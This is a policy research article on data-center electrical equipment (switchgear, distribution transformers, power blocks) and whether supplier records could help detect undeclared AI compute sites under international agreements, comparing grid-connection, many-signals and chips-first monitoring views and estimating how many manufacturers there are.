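# Medium-voltage switchgear and distribution transformers in data centers: fragmented supply and the limits of supplier-based monitoring

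## The electrical equipment between the substation and the servers

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and keeps them powered and cool. Small ones draw a few megawatts, but the campuses that companies now build for artificial intelligence draw hundreds, and some will pass a gigawatt, so they take power from the same transmission lines that feed cities. Those lines run at 100,000 volts or more, while the power bar inside a server rack runs at about 50 volts. A chain of equipment between the two lowers the voltage in steps, routes power around the site and cuts it off when something goes wrong.

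Medium-voltage switchgear and distribution transformers make up the middle of that chain. They are ordinary industrial products that factories, hospitals and electric utilities also buy. They interest people who work on AI governance because an international agreement to limit AI would need some way to find large undeclared computing sites, and such sites have to buy their electrical gear from someone. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list information from data center suppliers among the possible ways to reveal hidden AI data centers. *AML for AI as a Verification Mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes searching procurement and transaction records for the same purpose, much as banks search payments for signs of money laundering.

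High voltage here means above about 69 kilovolts (kV), medium voltage about 1 to 35 kV, and low voltage below 1 kV, though definitions vary between standards. Transformers are rated in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which is voltage times current. The usable power in megawatts (MW) is slightly lower, because in an alternating-current system the voltage and current do not peak at exactly the same moment. The ratio of MW to MVA is called the power factor. At a typical power factor of 0.95, a 3 MVA transformer delivers 2.85 MW.

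### Why the voltage stays high until close to the servers

Power is voltage times current, so a given amount of power needs less current at a higher voltage. A cable with resistance R carrying a current I loses I²R watts as heat, so doubling the current quadruples the loss.

In a three-phase system, which all large sites use, the current in each conductor is the power divided by (√3 × voltage × power factor). At a power factor of 0.95, a data hall that needs 10 MW draws about 184 amperes per conductor at 33 kV and nearly 12,700 at 480 volts. The current is 69 times larger at the lower voltage and would produce about 4,700 times as much heat in the same cable. Low-voltage distribution over distance therefore needs much more copper, which is its main cost.

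Higher voltage reduces current even in a single machine. In July 2026, the cooling manufacturer Trane and the electrical manufacturer Eaton published a reference design for a 1 GW campus. A 1,500-horsepower cooling pump in that design draws 1,420 amperes at 480 volts and 164 amperes at 4.16 kV, so the largest chillers and pumps run directly on medium voltage.

High voltage needs thick insulation and wide clearances, and it is dangerous to have near people. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024), a guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes medium voltage, often 11, 25 or 33 kV, as the usual compromise for bringing power to the building. The power is converted to low voltage just outside the data hall or next to it, and then to about 50 volts at the rack, where the currents become very large. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) puts the current for a 1 MW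 rack on a conventional 48-volt bus at about 20,000 amperes.

### From the transmission line to the rack

The SemiAnalysis guide dates from October 2024 and describes how designers laid out sites at that time. The basic path has changed little since. Trane and Eaton still call the conventional alternating-current layout dominant in 2026, although newer direct-current designs would remove some of the steps.

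Power arrives at a high-voltage substation on or beside the site, where a large power transformer lowers the voltage, for example from 230 kV to 33 kV. The transformer has two copper coils on a steel core. Alternating current in one coil produces a changing magnetic field, which drives a current in the other. The voltages are in the same ratio as the turns of wire in the coils, so this transformer needs about seven turns on the high-voltage side for each turn on the low-voltage side. Substation transformers for data centers are typically rated between 50 and 100 MVA. Manufacturers generally build them to order because each transmission line has its own characteristics, and in 2024 delivery took more than a year.

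(The guide gives the currents through an 80 MVA unit as roughly 350 amperes going in and 2,500 coming out. Those figures leave out the √3. On a three-phase line each conductor would carry about 200 and 1,400.)

The next piece of equipment, medium-voltage switchgear, is a row of factory-assembled metal cabinets that splits the incoming power into feeders, one for each building or group of transformers, and disconnects any feeder that develops a fault. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues list its components as circuit breakers, a switch, metering components and relays, cables, and two small instrument transformers, one for current and one for voltage. The instrument transformers scale thousands of volts and hundreds of amperes down to levels that a meter can handle. A relay compares the readings with preset limits. If a digger cuts a cable and the current jumps, the relay trips the breaker, which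 opens within a fraction of a second, and the other feeders stay live. Designers usually arrange the switchgear so that two separate sources can reach each data hall.

Each feeder ends at distribution transformers, which reduce medium voltage to low voltage. In a data center these are generally 2.5 or 3 MVA, a small fraction of the size of the substation's transformers, and they stand close to the hall they serve.

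Low-voltage switchgear comes directly after the distribution transformer. It looks much like medium-voltage switchgear and does the same job, but at 4,000 to 5,000 amperes. It usually contains an automatic transfer switch, which moves the load to a standby generator if the grid supply fails. The generator's capacity matches the transformer's. A 3 MW diesel generator has more than 4,000 horsepower, about as much as a locomotive, and a large site commonly has 20 or more generators.

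Generators take up to a minute to start, so an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps the servers running until then. In normal operation, the UPS converts alternating current to direct current, keeps a bank of batteries charged, and converts the power back, losing 3 to 5% of it. When the supply fails, the batteries take over within milliseconds and can usually carry the load for five to ten minutes. Some operators put smaller batteries in the racks and leave out the central UPS, which could save about 10% of the energy the power system consumes, according to *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026).

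From the UPS, power runs through distribution units and along overhead copper bars called busways to the racks. Some sources give the voltage at this stage in the United States as 480 volts and others as 415, but a single building can use both. Schneider Electric's *EcoStruxure Reference Design 109*, a layout for racks of Nvidia GB200 chips, distributes power at 480 volts and steps it down to 415 just before the racks. Power supplies in the rack then convert it to direct current at around 50 volts, and converters on the circuit boards bring it below one volt for the chips.

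### Forms of the equipment

Distribution transformers come in two main types, which differ in how they cool and insulate their coils. A liquid-filled transformer holds its coils in a tank of oil or a similar fluid. A pad-mounted transformer is a liquid-filled unit in a locked steel box, designed to sit outdoors on a concrete pad. Giga Energy, which makes pad-mounted transformers, describes them as three-phase units that connect the utility feed to a building's low-voltage system. Trane and Eaton also use liquid-filled transformers. A dry-type transformer relies on air and solid insulation, often cast resin. It is bulkier for the same rating, but it has no oil to leak or burn, so it is the easier choice indoors.

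A buyer can also order a distribution transformer joined to its switchgear as one assembly, called a unit substation. The factory wires and tests it, so the crew on site has less to do. Siemens' *Rewiring the Rules of Medium Voltage* describes a similar assembly that the company worked on with the developer Compass Datacenters, a skid carrying gas-insulated medium-voltage switchgear and a transformer. Such combined assemblies make sales records a little harder to interpret, because the same transformer may appear as a transformer in one order and as part of a "modular skid" in another.

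US federal rules define a distribution transformer as one with an input of 34.5 kV or less, an output of 600 volts or less and a capacity of 10 to 2,500 kVA, according to *Major Drivers of Long-Term Distribution Transformer Demand* by NREL, a US national laboratory for energy research. A 3 MVA (3,000 kVA) data center unit does the same job but slightly exceeds the capacity limit. NREL counted units up to 5 MVA because sizes have been growing. It estimates that the US has 60 to 80 million distribution transformers, most of them small units that utilities own. Large commercial and industrial customers own about 20%, according to historical estimates.

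### Power blocks and redundancy

Designers usually divide a data center's electrical system into repeated power blocks, which vendors also call pods or powertrains. Each block has a distribution transformer, switchgear, a generator and battery backup (UPS), and feeds one part of a server hall. *Mitigating Data Centers Load Risks and Enabling Grid Support Functions* (2026) describes large sites with a transformer, a diesel generator and two UPS systems for each pod. This design lets an owner build in phases, adding blocks as customers or chips arrive.

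Most blocks are a similar size. According to the SemiAnalysis guide, this is mainly because many industries use 3 MVA transformers and 3 MW generators, which makes them cheaper and easier to find than other sizes.

The low-voltage equipment probably also helps keep transformers near 3 MVA. Schneider Electric's main switchboards for the GB200 design are rated for 4,000 amperes at 480 volts, or 3.3 MVA. Fault current also limits transformer size. A 3 MVA transformer with a typical impedance of 5.75% can deliver about 63,000 amperes into a short circuit at 480 volts, and the same switchboards have a fault rating of 65,000 amperes. A much larger transformer would need either a higher impedance or switchgear with a higher fault rating. Larger transformers are possible, but using them at 480 volts means changing several products at once.

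Data centers also install spare capacity. If a site needs N units to carry its load, an N+1 design adds one more, so a site that needs ten transformers installs eleven. A 2N design has two complete sets, or twenty transformers. Many large operators use an intermediate design called four-for-three (or 4N3R, or 3+1), with four complete power systems, any three of which can carry the whole load. Each system normally runs at no more than 75% of its rating. If one fails, the other three take over its load and run at up to 100%. This design requires a third more equipment than the minimum needed to carry the load, while 2N requires twice the minimum.

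In the GB200 design, for example, a hall holds 3,456 GPUs and needs 7.4 MW for computing. Four 3 MW powertrains feed the hall, so 9 MW remain if one is out of service. Two more 1.5 MW powertrains supply most of the cooling, and either can carry that load alone. In total, the hall has 15 MW of powertrain capacity for a peak load of 10.5 MW.

Schneider Electric's *EcoStruxure Reference Design 100* uses three 2.5 MW powertrains, two of which are enough to carry the load. Vertiv's *2x 1.15MW NVIDIA Blackwell DGX SuperPODs* uses four units where three are enough, for a load of only 2.3 MW.

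### How much equipment a 150 MW campus needs

A campus with a peak load of 150 MW, including cooling, needs 158 MVA of transformer capacity at a power factor of 0.95. Two 80 MVA large power transformers cover that with only 2 MVA to spare. An owner who wants N+1 redundancy buys three and runs each at about two-thirds of its rating, as in the SemiAnalysis guide's example.

Each 3 MVA distribution transformer delivers 2.85 MW, so supplying 150 MW takes 53 of them (150 / 2.85 = 52.6). Four-for-three redundancy raises the number by a third, to about 70.

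The Microsoft building in the guide can be used to check this calculation. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate from aerial images that it has 48 MW of computing capacity in five halls, each with four 3 MVA transformers. That is 20 transformers, or one for every 2.4 MW of computing. Together they can deliver 57 MW, which leaves 9 MW for cooling and everything else. These figures fit the calculation without spares fairly well, but not the four-for-three arrangement, because with one transformer out, the other three in a hall could deliver only 8.55 MW, and the servers alone need 9.6 MW. Either the transformers can carry more than the estimate assumes, or the building keeps its spare capacity somewhere else.

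Two documents from 2026 allow a better test. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a working 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. The site has five buildings with four halls each, and each hall has three main switchboards of around 3 MW, for a total of 60. The paper gives the number of switchboards but not the number of transformers. However, each switchboard receives its power after the voltage conversion, so if one transformer feeds each switchboard, as in the block designs above, the site also has 60 transformers, plus any spares.

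*Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026), from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, presents a vendor-neutral design intended to let grid planners estimate equipment needs from a site's size. Its 100 MW computing site has 40 blocks of 2.5 MW, each with one distribution transformer. At the same ratio, a 150 MW site would need 60 transformers.

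| Basis | Site | Distribution transformers | Scaled to 150 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation, no spares | 150 MW total load | 53 | 53 |
| Calculation, four-for-three | 150 MW total load | about 70 | about 70 |
| Microsoft building, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | 48 MW computing | 20 | 63 |
| Meta site, Ardestani and colleagues | 150 MW | 60 (from switchboards) | 60 |
| Planning design, Challa and colleagues | 100 MW computing | 40 | 60 |

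The rows agree more closely than they should, since they do not all measure the same thing. The calculation starts from the total load, while the Microsoft and Argonne figures start from computing capacity alone. A campus with 150 MW of servers might draw 180 MW with cooling. The Argonne design also uses bigger transformers, 3.5 to 4 MVA for each 2.5 MW block, and its base version has no spares at this level. Installing four transformers for every three needed would raise its count from 60 to 80. Still, 50 to 80 transformers seems a safe range for a 150 MW campus, and 60 is a reasonable single guess.

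The number of large power transformers is less settled. Challa and colleagues allow 150 MVA for every 100 MW of computing, supplied by three 50 MVA transformers plus a spare. They plan in whole blocks of 100 MW, so a 150 MW site would count as two blocks and get eight transformers, compared with two or three in the SemiAnalysis guide. Even eight is far fewer than 60.

The SemiAnalysis guide puts a cluster of 20,840 Nvidia H100s at 25.9 MW of computing capacity. At the Microsoft building's ratio, one distribution transformer therefore supports a little under 2,000 H100s. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only five or six transformers, not counting spares, which is a small order by industrial standards.

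Blocks may get larger. In the July 2025 talk *Unit of Compute*, Panfil (2025), a vice president at the equipment maker Vertiv, projected that they will grow from 3 MW to 20 MW. At that size, a 150 MW campus would have eight blocks. Medium-voltage cooling also lowers the count, since a chiller that runs at 4.16 kV puts no load on the 480-volt transformers, although it does need medium-voltage equipment.

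### What supplier-based monitoring would require

Supplier-based monitoring means finding or confirming data centers from the orders, deliveries and service records of the companies that equip them. Manufacturers and assemblers (companies that build switchgear or power modules from other firms' parts) would report to a national authority what they sold, the number and rating of the units, who bought them, where they went and who services them. International inspectors would then check samples of those records, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) suggests for sales of AI hardware. The scheme has three requirements. First, there must be so few suppliers that a short list of reporting companies covers nearly all sales. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2025) base the chip production registry in *Mechanisms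 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* on bottleneck firms. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider chip tracking feasible because one company makes almost all advanced chips and three companies make the memory used with them. Second, an order for a data center must look different from an order for a hospital or a factory. Third, the buyer must be traceable from the paperwork to a site. This is sometimes easy. The Daily Beast's *Musk's AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate* reports that US customs data tied transformer shipments from Shanghai to the Colossus data center of Elon Musk's company xAI. But when a supplier works through a regional electrical contractor, as in MCE's *Transformer & Switchgear Project Supporting a Major U.S. Data Center*, the order may carry the contractor's name.

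## Three views on what equipment suppliers can reveal

No AI agreement yet uses supplier-based monitoring, so disagreements about it are mostly about predictions. The arguments fall into three groups. On the grid-connection view, supplier records are useful only at a site's high-voltage substation. On the many-signals view, records from every level are useful, including those for switchgear and distribution transformers, because a monitor can combine them with other evidence. On the chips-first view, monitors should not focus on electrical suppliers at any voltage, because AI chips are easier to track than the buildings that hold them. Few writers hold any of these views without qualification, and some make good arguments for two.

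### Monitoring only at the grid connection

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) explains why governments might find it easier to govern AI through computing power than through data, algorithms or skilled people. Large-scale computing is detectable because it takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up what each one can do. Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain, which Sastry and colleagues call a key factor that strengthens the other three properties.

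Their examples are extreme. TSMC of Taiwan, which makes almost all advanced chips, prints circuits using extreme ultraviolet light machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer cannot simply start making them when demand rises. In 2024 Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data center GPUs.

Concentrated supply is easier to supervise, because a monitor can station inspectors at a handful of factories and compare what goes in with what comes out. It also leaves a violator with no other supplier to buy from, which is probably more important. Suppose most suppliers report their sales and a few do not. An honest buyer chooses on price and delivery time and will probably appear in the records, but a violator who knows which companies report will buy from one that doesn't. Whether any capable supplier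 is outside the scheme therefore matters more than the average share of sales the monitor sees, and the more suppliers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is outside.

This reasoning applies to only some electrical equipment. A short list of reporting companies might cover the substation, because a 150 MW campus needs only a handful of custom-built large power transformers. But no short list would cover the equipment downstream of the substation. The same campus needs about 60 standard distribution transformers, and switchgear is even harder to cover because assemblers can sell cabinets full of circuit breakers that they didn't make.

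A monitor who accepts this view may lose little. Any campus that draws on the transmission network needs a substation, and the switchgear and distribution transformers behind it serve the same site. Finding the substation therefore locates the site, and records of the downstream equipment would only point to the same place.

This conclusion about electrical suppliers applies the principle about chips, but nobody seems to have published it. The closest published work, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), is about data centers on the seabed. It notes that an ordinary data center needs concrete, structural steel and cooling contractors, and that tens of thousands of firms worldwide are qualified to do this work. An underwater data center needs a pressure vessel, and only about 14 to 17 countries can design and build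 full-sized submarines. It also needs a cable to shore. About 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the heavy power cables. The paper therefore recommends monitoring the shipyards and the ships, but warns that this advantage would shrink if many yards began serial production of data center capsules.

Their paper does not discuss transformers or switchgear, but it makes the same contrast between specialized equipment with few makers and ordinary equipment with many, and it reaches the same conclusion about where to look.

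This view is weakest in its claim that supplier records are useful only at the substation. Concentration is just one reason a product may be easy to follow. A large power transformer is custom-ordered for a known substation, and the utility that owns the line has to agree to the connection. Those facts would help a monitor even if fifty companies made such transformers. Conversely, a product with three makers could be hard to follow if all three sold through distributors. Records that work well at the substation may also be useful elsewhere, depending on how complete they have to be.

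### Combining weak signals from every level

The idea of monitoring equipment purchases predates the current interest in transformers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers the risk that a country secretly keeps AI chips in buildings it has not declared as data centers. Among other measures, it suggests monitoring purchases of equipment for building and operating data centers. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) propose that governments use customs data to track key components of large AI facilities, in addition to using satellite images and energy monitoring.

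Baker and colleagues present the most developed version in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They want to detect the use of thousands of AI chips over several months by a state determined to hide it. Their plan has six main layers of verification. Three are technical and use features of the chips or devices attached to them, and three depend on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. Information from data center suppliers is one of 15 supplementary mechanisms, and it includes public statements and documents that suppliers would disclose privately. They include it because a data center has many specialized components besides its chips.

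Baker and colleagues give a mechanism the lower rank of "supplementary" if its scope seems highly limited or if a violator could clearly get around it, even when inspectors apply it well.

Baker and colleagues keep such mechanisms because getting around a weak check can expose a violator to a stronger one. In their example, a state that puts a data center underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and that company's employees could talk. Much the same could happen with electrical equipment. A buyer who wants to stay out of the records might set up a shell company, order through a contractor abroad and have the cabinets relabeled on the way. Every step adds people who know that something is odd. Baker and colleagues include suppliers' staff among potential whistleblowers, so a supplier can be a source of information even when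 its paperwork is clean. They concede that a sensible violator would hide the data center somewhere less exotic, perhaps underground or inside what looks like another kind of facility, but they expect that to cost more and involve more accomplices too.

The anti-money-laundering proposal on LessWrong relies even more on combining data sources. Analysts would link company registrations and ownership chains, server imports, building permits, grid connection requests, job advertisements, satellite images and water use figures into one network of companies, sites and purchases. They would look for signs such as split orders and upgrades to electrical infrastructure. The post describes the idea as very raw and gives no error rates.

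The comparison with banking is still a good one. A bank that reports a suspicious payment does not have to prove a crime. Investigators read many such reports together, and a pattern across them can justify a closer look when no single payment would. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) makes the same comparison. US law requires banks to report transactions above a certain size, so criminals split their money into smaller amounts, a practice called structuring, which investigators can detect. Rahman thinks a regulator could similarly audit organizations it suspects of undisclosed purchases, and that private companies in market economies would find it very hard to conceal purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars. However, most of that money would go to AI hardware and very little to transformers.

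An incomplete signal can be useful, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that a country has 10,000 industrial buildings large enough for a hidden data center, and that only one contains one. Supplier records have a 50% chance of flagging that building, and they also flag 5% of the other buildings. Inspectors who visit every flagged building will make about 500 visits and have a 50% chance of finding the data center. Nearly all of those visits will be wasted, but 500 visits to randomly chosen buildings would have only a 5% chance of finding it.

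The inspectors could add two more signals that are no better than the first, such as an odd pattern of electricity use and a building with no obvious business in it. They would then visit a building only if at least two of the three signals flag it. For the hidden site, the chance of that is 3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³, which is still 50%. For an innocent building, it is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The inspectors would visit about 73 buildings instead of 500, with the same chance of finding the site.

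This works only if the signals are independent, which is a big assumption for supplier records. A company that builds a cold-storage warehouse will order transformers, apply for a grid connection and get a building permit in the same year, all for the same innocent reason. If the false alarms always coincide, the inspectors still have to make 500 visits. A violator who hides behind one good shell company may also suppress several signals at once. The real error rates are also unknown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no published study gives a false positive rate for detecting AI training from power use. Nobody seems to have measured one for transformer orders either.

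In at least one case, partial records revealed equipment from below the grid connection. Oligarch Watch's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* describes transformer shipments to xAI, using US customs data compiled by a commercial platform. The shipments totaled 2,218 metric tons in 1,069 packages. Some units exceeded 10,000 kVA, and others were between 650 and 10,000 kVA, which includes the usual size of distribution transformers. Journalists could therefore find this equipment without any supplier having to report it. But xAI was not hiding its data center, and customs records cover only goods that cross a border.

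Supplier records can also help check sites that an operator has declared. If the operator reports a load of 50 MW but its suppliers have delivered sixty 3 MVA transformers, either the site has an unusually large number of spares or the declaration is wrong. This check works even with incomplete records, but it can only flag sites with too much equipment, since too little may just mean that some suppliers did not report.

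The best argument for electrical records may be that they are tied to a location. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organization Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so a fuller search would locate more. An inspector who knows which company owns a chip still doesn't know which building to visit. A transformer weighs several tons, and somebody has to deliver it to an address, connect it and come back to service it.

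### Following the chips instead

In an appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking AI chips rather than data centers. They have in mind a well-resourced state that is trying to cheat.

Such a state could avoid building one enormous campus by using distributed training, in which several sites work on the same AI model and exchange updates over a network. Scher and Thiergart imagine a state dividing a training run that needs 100,000 H100 chips among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. They think a government could easily afford this even if it made the run 30% more expensive. Each site would need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they judge that a state could probably hide a site of that size. About 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 MW of capacity when they wrote, and the US Navy alone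 has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output of tens of megawatts or more. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the computing that needs 6 MW today would need less than 1.5 MW in three years.

A site with 5,000 H100s needs about three distribution transformers, not counting spares. The 20 sites would need about 60, as many as a single 150 MW campus, but they could split them into 20 small orders from 20 different suppliers.

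Violators might also not need to order new transformers if they move into an old data center or a closed factory, where the electrical equipment is already in place. This seems to be the hardest problem for supplier-based monitoring at any voltage. Service records might still help, but only if someone calls in the manufacturer to service the equipment.

Precision is another reason to prefer chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to work other than AI, though the building boom since then has presumably lowered that share. A rule that covered all medium and large data centers would send inspectors into hundreds or thousands of buildings with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. The inspectors would still have to look for AI chips once they were there. Electrical records are even less precise, since most switchgear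 buyers do not run a data center.

Their remaining argument, about supply chain concentration, counts against electrical monitoring. Fewer than 20 fabrication plants are needed to make AI chips, so a monitor looking for a narrow supply chain would do much better with chips than with electrical equipment.

Scher and Thiergart expect international agreements to benefit from monitoring both data center construction and chips. They think monitoring data centers alone may be enough where nobody is trying very hard to cheat, as with domestic regulation, but they consider monitoring chips more reliable against a hostile state.

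Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of an agreement into three sub-problems: preventing violations at monitored sites, making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding capacity that is already hidden. They think the first two remain manageable even when a violation requires few chips, because inspectors can track individual chips from the factory onward. Finding hidden capacity gets harder as sites get smaller. Sales records are one way to search for it, along with public documents, informants and whistleblowers.

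Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that cooling equipment usually reveals a data center larger than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW. (An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip.) A 10 MW site fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a satellite analyst would notice such equipment on a small building. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100 kW site fits into a 12-meter container. If the owner takes active steps to hide the site, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think that inspectors could rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

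The 10 MW figure rests on only one open analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. In that analysis, a program for classifying satellite images found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Other methods may detect smaller sites. Parshall (2026) argues in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that electricity data could reveal undisguised sites with as few as 16 chips.

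More importantly, the figure mainly concerns features that satellites can see, such as cooling towers, and sales records do not depend on these. Koopmanschap and Barten do expect such information to become scarcer at small sites, which employ fewer people and attract less attention. That is plausible, but they do not test it for electrical equipment, and there is no obvious reason why an order for three distribution transformers would leave less paperwork than an order for six.

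Supplier-based monitoring would miss sites too small to need their own medium-voltage equipment, however. Rahman models a violator who spreads the hardware over sites of at most 16 H100-equivalents each, the largest cluster that could go unregistered under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Two such sites, with $1.6 million of hardware, could break that proposal's limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for training a model. About 100 sites could match the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, and 625 sites could match that of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B for $441 million. Each site would draw a few tens of kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply from its existing low-voltage connection, so the violator would buy no medium-voltage equipment.

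Rahman's figures also suggest why a violator with larger ambitions might not use sites this small. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 4,706 of them and $3.8 billion of hardware, and a single well-planned cluster could produce an equally good model with about a fifth of the computation. These numbers are extrapolations, because the largest published run with this family of methods used only 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Costs rise much less steeply with bigger sites, so a violator has a strong incentive to use them, but they need transformers. A violator with many sites must also rent more buildings, place more orders and hire more installers. Rahman, whose main recommendation is to track chips, counts this as an advantage for investigators, which supports the many-signals view.

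The chips-first view has most trouble with chips that companies have already sold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that monitoring new production is not enough, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Better algorithms make this worse. If the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by two-thirds each year, as the paper estimates, so does the size of cluster that inspectors need to worry about.

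Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips may remain unaccounted for after a serious effort to trace them. If all of them were H100s, they would need more than 500 distribution transformers and over a gigawatt of power. That would be very hard to miss on one campus. If the chips were split across 200 sites of 5,000 each, there would be 200 orders for about three transformers each, or fewer orders if some sites already had their own transformers.

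Electrical records are therefore most valuable where chip tracking has failed or started too late. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement brings all new chips under control, the search for hidden capacity is needed only when the agreement begins. But the owners of hidden sites may have bought their transformers years earlier. A monitor would then need old sales records as well as new ones, and it is unclear how long a small switchgear assembler keeps its records.

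### Four questions that divide the views

People disagree partly because they picture different violators. Someone who imagines a secret 150 MW campus will naturally think of the substation, which won't occur to someone who imagines 5,000 chips in an old factory. The minimum size of site that inspectors must be able to find should be set in the agreement. The rest of the disagreement is largely about facts, and four questions cover most of it.

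The grid-connection view depends on few companies making large power transformers and many making everything after them in the supply chain. If many companies also make the substation equipment, and some of them are in countries that would stay outside an agreement, that view loses its basis and chips look like a better target for monitoring. On the other hand, hundreds of assemblers might all buy their circuit breakers from a few manufacturers. A monitor could then follow the breakers, which would strengthen the many-signals view.

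The choice among these views also depends on whether a monitor can tell a data center's order from other orders. If data centers order equipment in unusual quantities or combinations, even incomplete records can give inspectors leads, as the many-signals view requires. But if a hospital's order looks the same, switchgear records will add mostly false alarms. That would favor monitoring only the equipment at the grid connection, which is too large for most other buyers, or monitoring the chips instead.

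The case for each view also depends on which sites can be identified from their grid connections. If nearly every site relevant to an agreement has its own high-voltage substation, there is little reason to look at equipment further downstream. Some sites will not have one, because they take medium-voltage power from a local utility, generate their own or use an existing factory's connection. The more such sites matter, the weaker the grid-connection view becomes. Purchases of new transformers and switchgear for these sites would leave a trail, which would favor the many-signals view, but if a violator reused old equipment, only the chips would be left to track.

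Lastly, new power designs could change who the suppliers are. Data centers may begin to replace distribution transformers and some of their switchgear with power electronics that few other customers want. If only a few companies can make the new equipment, a monitor could track it downstream of the grid connection almost as easily as it tracks equipment at the substation, which would favor the many-signals view. If dozens of companies learn to make it, little would change. Either way, conventional transformers will still be sold to factories and hospitals, so a violator willing to accept an older, less efficient design could keep buying them.

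## How many companies make the equipment

Before the US Department of Energy tightened its efficiency standards for distribution transformers in April 2024, it had to work out which companies would need to comply. Its final rule in the Federal Register (2024) identifies 36 companies that make or sell distribution transformers in the United States. At least two of them only relabel units that another company builds, so at most 34 are manufacturers. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026) still relied on that count.

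The department also splits the market by type. Liquid-filled units make up more than 80% of shipments, and seven manufacturers supply more than 80% of them. Medium-voltage dry-type units make up less than 1% of shipments, and eight manufacturers supply more than 80% of them. The remaining 16% or so are low-voltage dry-type units, and 11 manufacturers supply more than 80% of them. Low-voltage units adjust the voltage inside a building, such as from 480 to 415 volts in Schneider Electric's GB200 design, and do not step down medium voltage. At least three of the 34 companies make only low-voltage units, so at most 31 make the transformers that connect a data hall to the medium-voltage network.

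Thirty-one companies is a small number compared with the thousands of banks that US regulators supervise, all of which take part in the anti-money-laundering system. The transformer manufacturers also already report to the government. The U.S. Department of Energy requires certification reports and sets record-keeping rules, and it used its database of certified models to help find the 34 companies. Those filings cover efficiency, not customers, but an American monitor would at least start with the manufacturers' names.

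Small orders would be hard to spot in the last fifth of the market, which is supplied by companies outside the leading eight. Manufacturers shipped about 1.5 million distribution transformers in 2021. If fewer than 1% were medium-voltage dry-type units, the whole market for those was under 15,000, and the companies outside the leading eight shipped at most 3,000 of them. An order for 60 might stand out among those companies, but an order for three, enough for a site with 5,000 H100s, would not. Many of the smaller manufacturers specialize in products such as transformers that reduce harmonics (distortion that electronic loads put on the current), so a slightly odd specification would not surprise them either.

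The manufacturer may not know who the final customer is. More than 90% of electric utilities buy transformers directly from the factory, but commercial and industrial buyers usually go through distributors, according to the Congressional Research Service. Monitoring only the 31 manufacturers would therefore often identify a distributor instead of the final customer. A scheme would have to include distributors as well to identify those customers, and there seems to be no count of how many distributors there are.

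Many of the factories are also abroad. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate that the United States imports 25 to 30% of its finished distribution transformers. The Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026) puts the figure at about 50%. Imports may have grown since 2023, or the two figures may be counted differently, because one large unit can cost as much as dozens of small ones. Either way, a large part of the supply comes from plants that the US government cannot inspect without another country's consent. Mexico is the biggest source, accounting for 34% of US transformer imports of all sizes by value.

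### Switchgear and the concentration index

There is no official count of this kind for switchgear, only estimates that market research companies sell to investors and manufacturers. MarketsandMarkets' *Schneider Electric and ABB are Leading Players in the Switchgear Market*, from September 2026, puts the combined share of the five largest suppliers (Schneider Electric, Eaton, ABB, Siemens and GE Vernova) at 20 to 35% of world sales. Regional and local manufacturers, many of them in China and India, account for the rest.

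Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of 100 equal companies scores 100. US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Squaring gives large companies most of the weight, so a reasonable estimate doesn't require every small company's share.

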